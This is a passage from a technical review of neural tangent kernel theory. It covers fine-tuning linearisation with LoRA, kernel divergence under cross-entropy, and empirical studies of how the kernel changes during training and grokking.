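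They also adapted the kernel to Adam. Early in training, Adam moves each parameter by an amount that depends on the gradient's sign and hardly on its size, so the adapted kernel replaces one of the two gradients in the inner product with its signs. LoRA freezes the pretrained weight matrices and trains a low-rank correction to each. They show that its kernel is almost the same as for full fine-tuning if the rank is large enough, because LoRA initially applies a random projection to the gradients, and random projections nearly preserve inner products.

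Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, try to enforce the linear regime by adding a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. They then measure how far the outputs end up from those of the linearised model. The table shows part of their results for LoRA on RoBERTa-base. CoLA is the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

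| Task | Penalty λ | Distance moved | Gap to the linearised model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty keeps the parameters close to their starting values and barely reduces accuracy for λ up to 10, but it does much less to close the gap. On CoLA the distance falls by a factor of 3.4 and the gap by only 28%. On SST-2 the gap is larger with a weak penalty than with none. For a single set of parameters, the error of a linearisation should shrink as the square of the distance, which would be a factor of 12 on CoLA. But the gap is measured between two separately trained models, so it also includes any difference between their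 training paths. The paper's theoretical bound has the same weakness, since it grows in proportion to training time and doesn't go to zero however strong the penalty is. The title's claim is therefore stronger than these measurements support.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the kernel's condition number to predict, before training, which tasks will be hard. Computing it from only 32 examples took 33 to 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took 187 to 46,096 seconds. When they trained the same two layers on four tasks, the tasks with higher condition numbers always had higher training loss. The condition number is of little use for comparing choices of layers on a single task. On IMDb film reviews, it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 across these choices, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. Because the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, they added 0.0001 to every eigenvalue,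 so the condition number mostly reflects the largest one.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the argument to training that starts from pretrained weights. It proves that the kernel stays stable for networks that include transformer decoders, if the width and hidden dimension are large enough. *LARK* (2026), which studies how to choose reasoning examples for training one language model on the output of another, includes lazy training and a stable kernel among the assumptions it uses to justify a bound. Its condition on the eigenvalues is milder than usual because it covers only the directions in which the residual lies.

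### Classification and long training

A wide network's kernel can stay constant for all time with the squared loss, but not with cross-entropy and labels that give one class a probability of exactly 1. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves the cross-entropy result for the kernel of the logits, the outputs before softmax, in fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width.

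Suppose, for contradiction, that the kernel stays close to its infinite-width limit forever. Its smallest eigenvalue then stays above a positive number, so training drives the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1 and the logits towards infinity. But in a network of finite width, unbounded logits require an unbounded kernel, which contradicts the assumption.

For a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained and no biases, the last step takes one line. Each neuron contributes (σ(wⱼ·x)² + aⱼ²‖x‖²)/m to K(x, x) if it is active on x, and this is at least 2|aⱼ|σ(wⱼ·x)‖x‖/m. Adding up the neurons gives

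K(x, x) ≥ 2‖x‖ |f(x)| / √m.

If the logit f(x) goes to infinity, so does the kernel. The theorem guarantees only a departure of at least λ∞/(2n²), where λ∞ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. For n = 100 examples and λ∞ = 0.1, this bound is 0.000005. Yu and colleagues say they have not proved that the kernel tends to infinity, although their experiments suggest it.

The inequality also shows that wide networks may take a very long time to get there, because it is uninformative until |f| reaches order √m. The two-layer network without an activation function from the previous section gives an explicit time scale. With one example and a starting output of zero, its kernel is 2√(1 + f²/m) for any loss. Under cross-entropy, the logit grows only logarithmically in time. For a width of 10,000, gradient flow gives the following.

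| Logit | Predicted probability of the correct class | Change in the kernel | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 99% | +0.1% | 51 |
| 14.2 | 99.99993% | +1% | about 700,000 |
| 173 | 1 − 10⁻⁷⁵ | +100% | more than 10⁷⁴ |

In this model the kernel does diverge, but too slowly for anyone to observe. It moves much sooner with harder data and deeper networks. Yu and colleagues placed six points around a circle with alternating labels and trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The outputs at all six points kept growing, and the kernel moved far from its starting shape. A four-layer network of width 500, trained for 100,000 epochs to tell odd from even handwritten digits, showed the same divergence at three selected inputs.

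Plenk and colleagues identified two conditions that each keep the logits' kernel nearly constant throughout training in wide enough networks: a penalty for moving away from the initial parameters, or smoothed labels. The kernel stays nearly constant because the logits that minimize the loss are then finite. Suppose one example has a kernel value of 1 and a starting logit of 0. With labels smoothed to 95% and 5%, training ends at a logit of 2.9. With ordinary labels and a penalty strength of 0.01, it ends at about 3.4, which gives the correct label a probability of 97%. The drawback of both conditions is that the cross-entropy no longer approaches zero.

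Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even experiment to check this. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged again. With smoothed labels it settled, but only after moving noticeably from its starting value. With a penalty of 0.01 it stayed almost constant even at a fairly small width. They expected the result for smoothed labels, because the width their theorem requires without a penalty depends on how steeply the loss rises around its minimum, and smoothed cross-entropy is quite flat there.

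Their theorem also makes a weaker assumption about the kernel's eigenvalues than the squared-loss results do. With the penalty, the kernel must stay constant but doesn't have to be positive definite. The theorem gives a formula for the trained network's predictions on new inputs. They use it to calculate, without retraining the network each time, how much the predictions vary between random starts.

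### Early measurements, 2019 to 2023

Lee and colleagues tested the constant kernel in 2019 under favourable conditions. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps and measured the relative change in the kernel at several widths. Their theory bounds this change by order 1/√m, but the measured change was closer to 1/m, which fits the earlier calculation for the tanh network. They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the squared loss, and its training curves closely resembled those of its linearised version.

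Standard training uses larger steps or momentum, which take the parameters further from their starting point. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained this way as performing significantly better than the kernel approximation. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort and co-workers followed the kernel through ordinary training runs for several architectures and datasets. The kernel changed rapidly at first, then more slowly and at a steady pace. Within three or four epochs, a kernel machine built from the partly trained network performed about three times better than one built from the network at initialisation. A kernel machine built between 15% and 45% of the way through training matched the performance of the fully trained network.

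Vyas and co-workers disagreed about the later phase, finding that the kernel keeps changing through most of training. They also found that a kernel taken from a network pretrained on a fixed number of examples still improves more slowly with data than the network does. In both studies, the kernel at initialisation describes the trained network poorly.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, asked whether networks of practical width meet the conditions of a convergence theorem. The theorem concerns natural gradient descent, a method that rescales the gradient using curvature information. It has two conditions:

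- The smallest eigenvalue λ0 of the starting kernel matrix is positive.
- Within a distance 3‖r(0)‖/√λ0 of the start, the matrix J of output gradients changes by at most √λ0/6.

The first condition was easy to meet. For 16 synthetic examples, λ0 rose sharply at a width of about 500, and a convolutional network on 400 CIFAR-10 images met the condition even when narrow. The second condition was not met in any experiment, including one on a two-layer network with ten million neurons. In the convolutional network, J changed by many orders of magnitude more than the condition allows, and the excess grew with more data.

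So these networks had a well-conditioned kernel at the start, but it wasn't constant. But the second condition is very strict. The allowed change in J scales with √λ0 and the radius with 1/√λ0, so a small eigenvalue both tightens the limit and enlarges the ball where it must hold. For ReLU networks, the change in J shrinks only like m^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times the width. The condition is also sufficient, not necessary, and Wenger and colleagues tested random points on the edge of the ball instead of points that training visits. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these networks, but they may still converge.

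They also tested two practical recommendations based on the constant kernel. The first applies to algorithms that repeatedly choose between actions and use the kernel to estimate how uncertain each choice is. With the amount of exploration set by the theory, the algorithm explored almost all the time and did worse than every alternative except choosing at random. Raising the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. The second is to use wide networks when learning several tasks in sequence, because a network whose weights barely move should forget less. A shallow network did forget less as it grew wider. Wide convolutional networks forgot less only when training on each task stopped early, and those trained to high accuracy forgot as much as narrower ones.

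### Measurements since 2025

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training inputs over 800 epochs. The distance from a fixed reference kernel drops sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stays near zero, and the kernel matrix looks the same from epoch 219 to epoch 799. The paper presents this as confirmation that the kernel stabilises quickly. The results do support a constant kernel for the last three quarters of training, but they also show that the kernel at initialisation differs from the later one, so a prediction made before training would use the wrong kernel. Ten inputs are also too few to reveal much about the small eigenvalues.

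*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) studies training with steps large enough that the kernel's largest eigenvalue hovers around the stability limit. Its experiments include a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, and a small BERT language model fine-tuned on 1,024 film reviews. Larger steps aligned the trained kernel more closely with the labels. The kernel therefore changes in a way that makes the labels easier to fit, rather than drifting at random.

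The clearest evidence on the timing comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. In 2023 Kumar and co-workers proposed that the network first behaves like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, and that the delayed improvement begins when the kernel starts to change. Zheng and co-workers tested this in 2024 by computing one minus the cosine similarity between kernel matrices at different epochs. This measure ignores changes in the kernel's overall size and detects only changes in the pattern of influence between examples. They found that the kernel changed substantially before the improvement on new data began.

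*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in its own experiments. The internal representations and the final layer were both changing before test accuracy rose. The kernel's alignment with the labels rose steadily in Kumar and co-workers' simple example, but in these experiments it sometimes fell and then rose again. Describing training as a fixed-kernel phase followed by a learning phase is therefore too simple, at least for these networks.

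*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) offers a reason why the kernel keeps changing after the network has fitted the training data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, leaves a small residual that continues to change the kernel, which would stop changing if the residuals were exactly zero. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Lin on transformers and fully connected networks trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock). The leading eigenvectors of their kernels line up with waves of particular frequencies, which are the natural features for this task, and the alignment changes during grokking. These are small models on artificial tasks, and the language-model measurements described above were all made during fine-tuning, so none of these results shows how the kernel behaves during the pretraining of a large language model.
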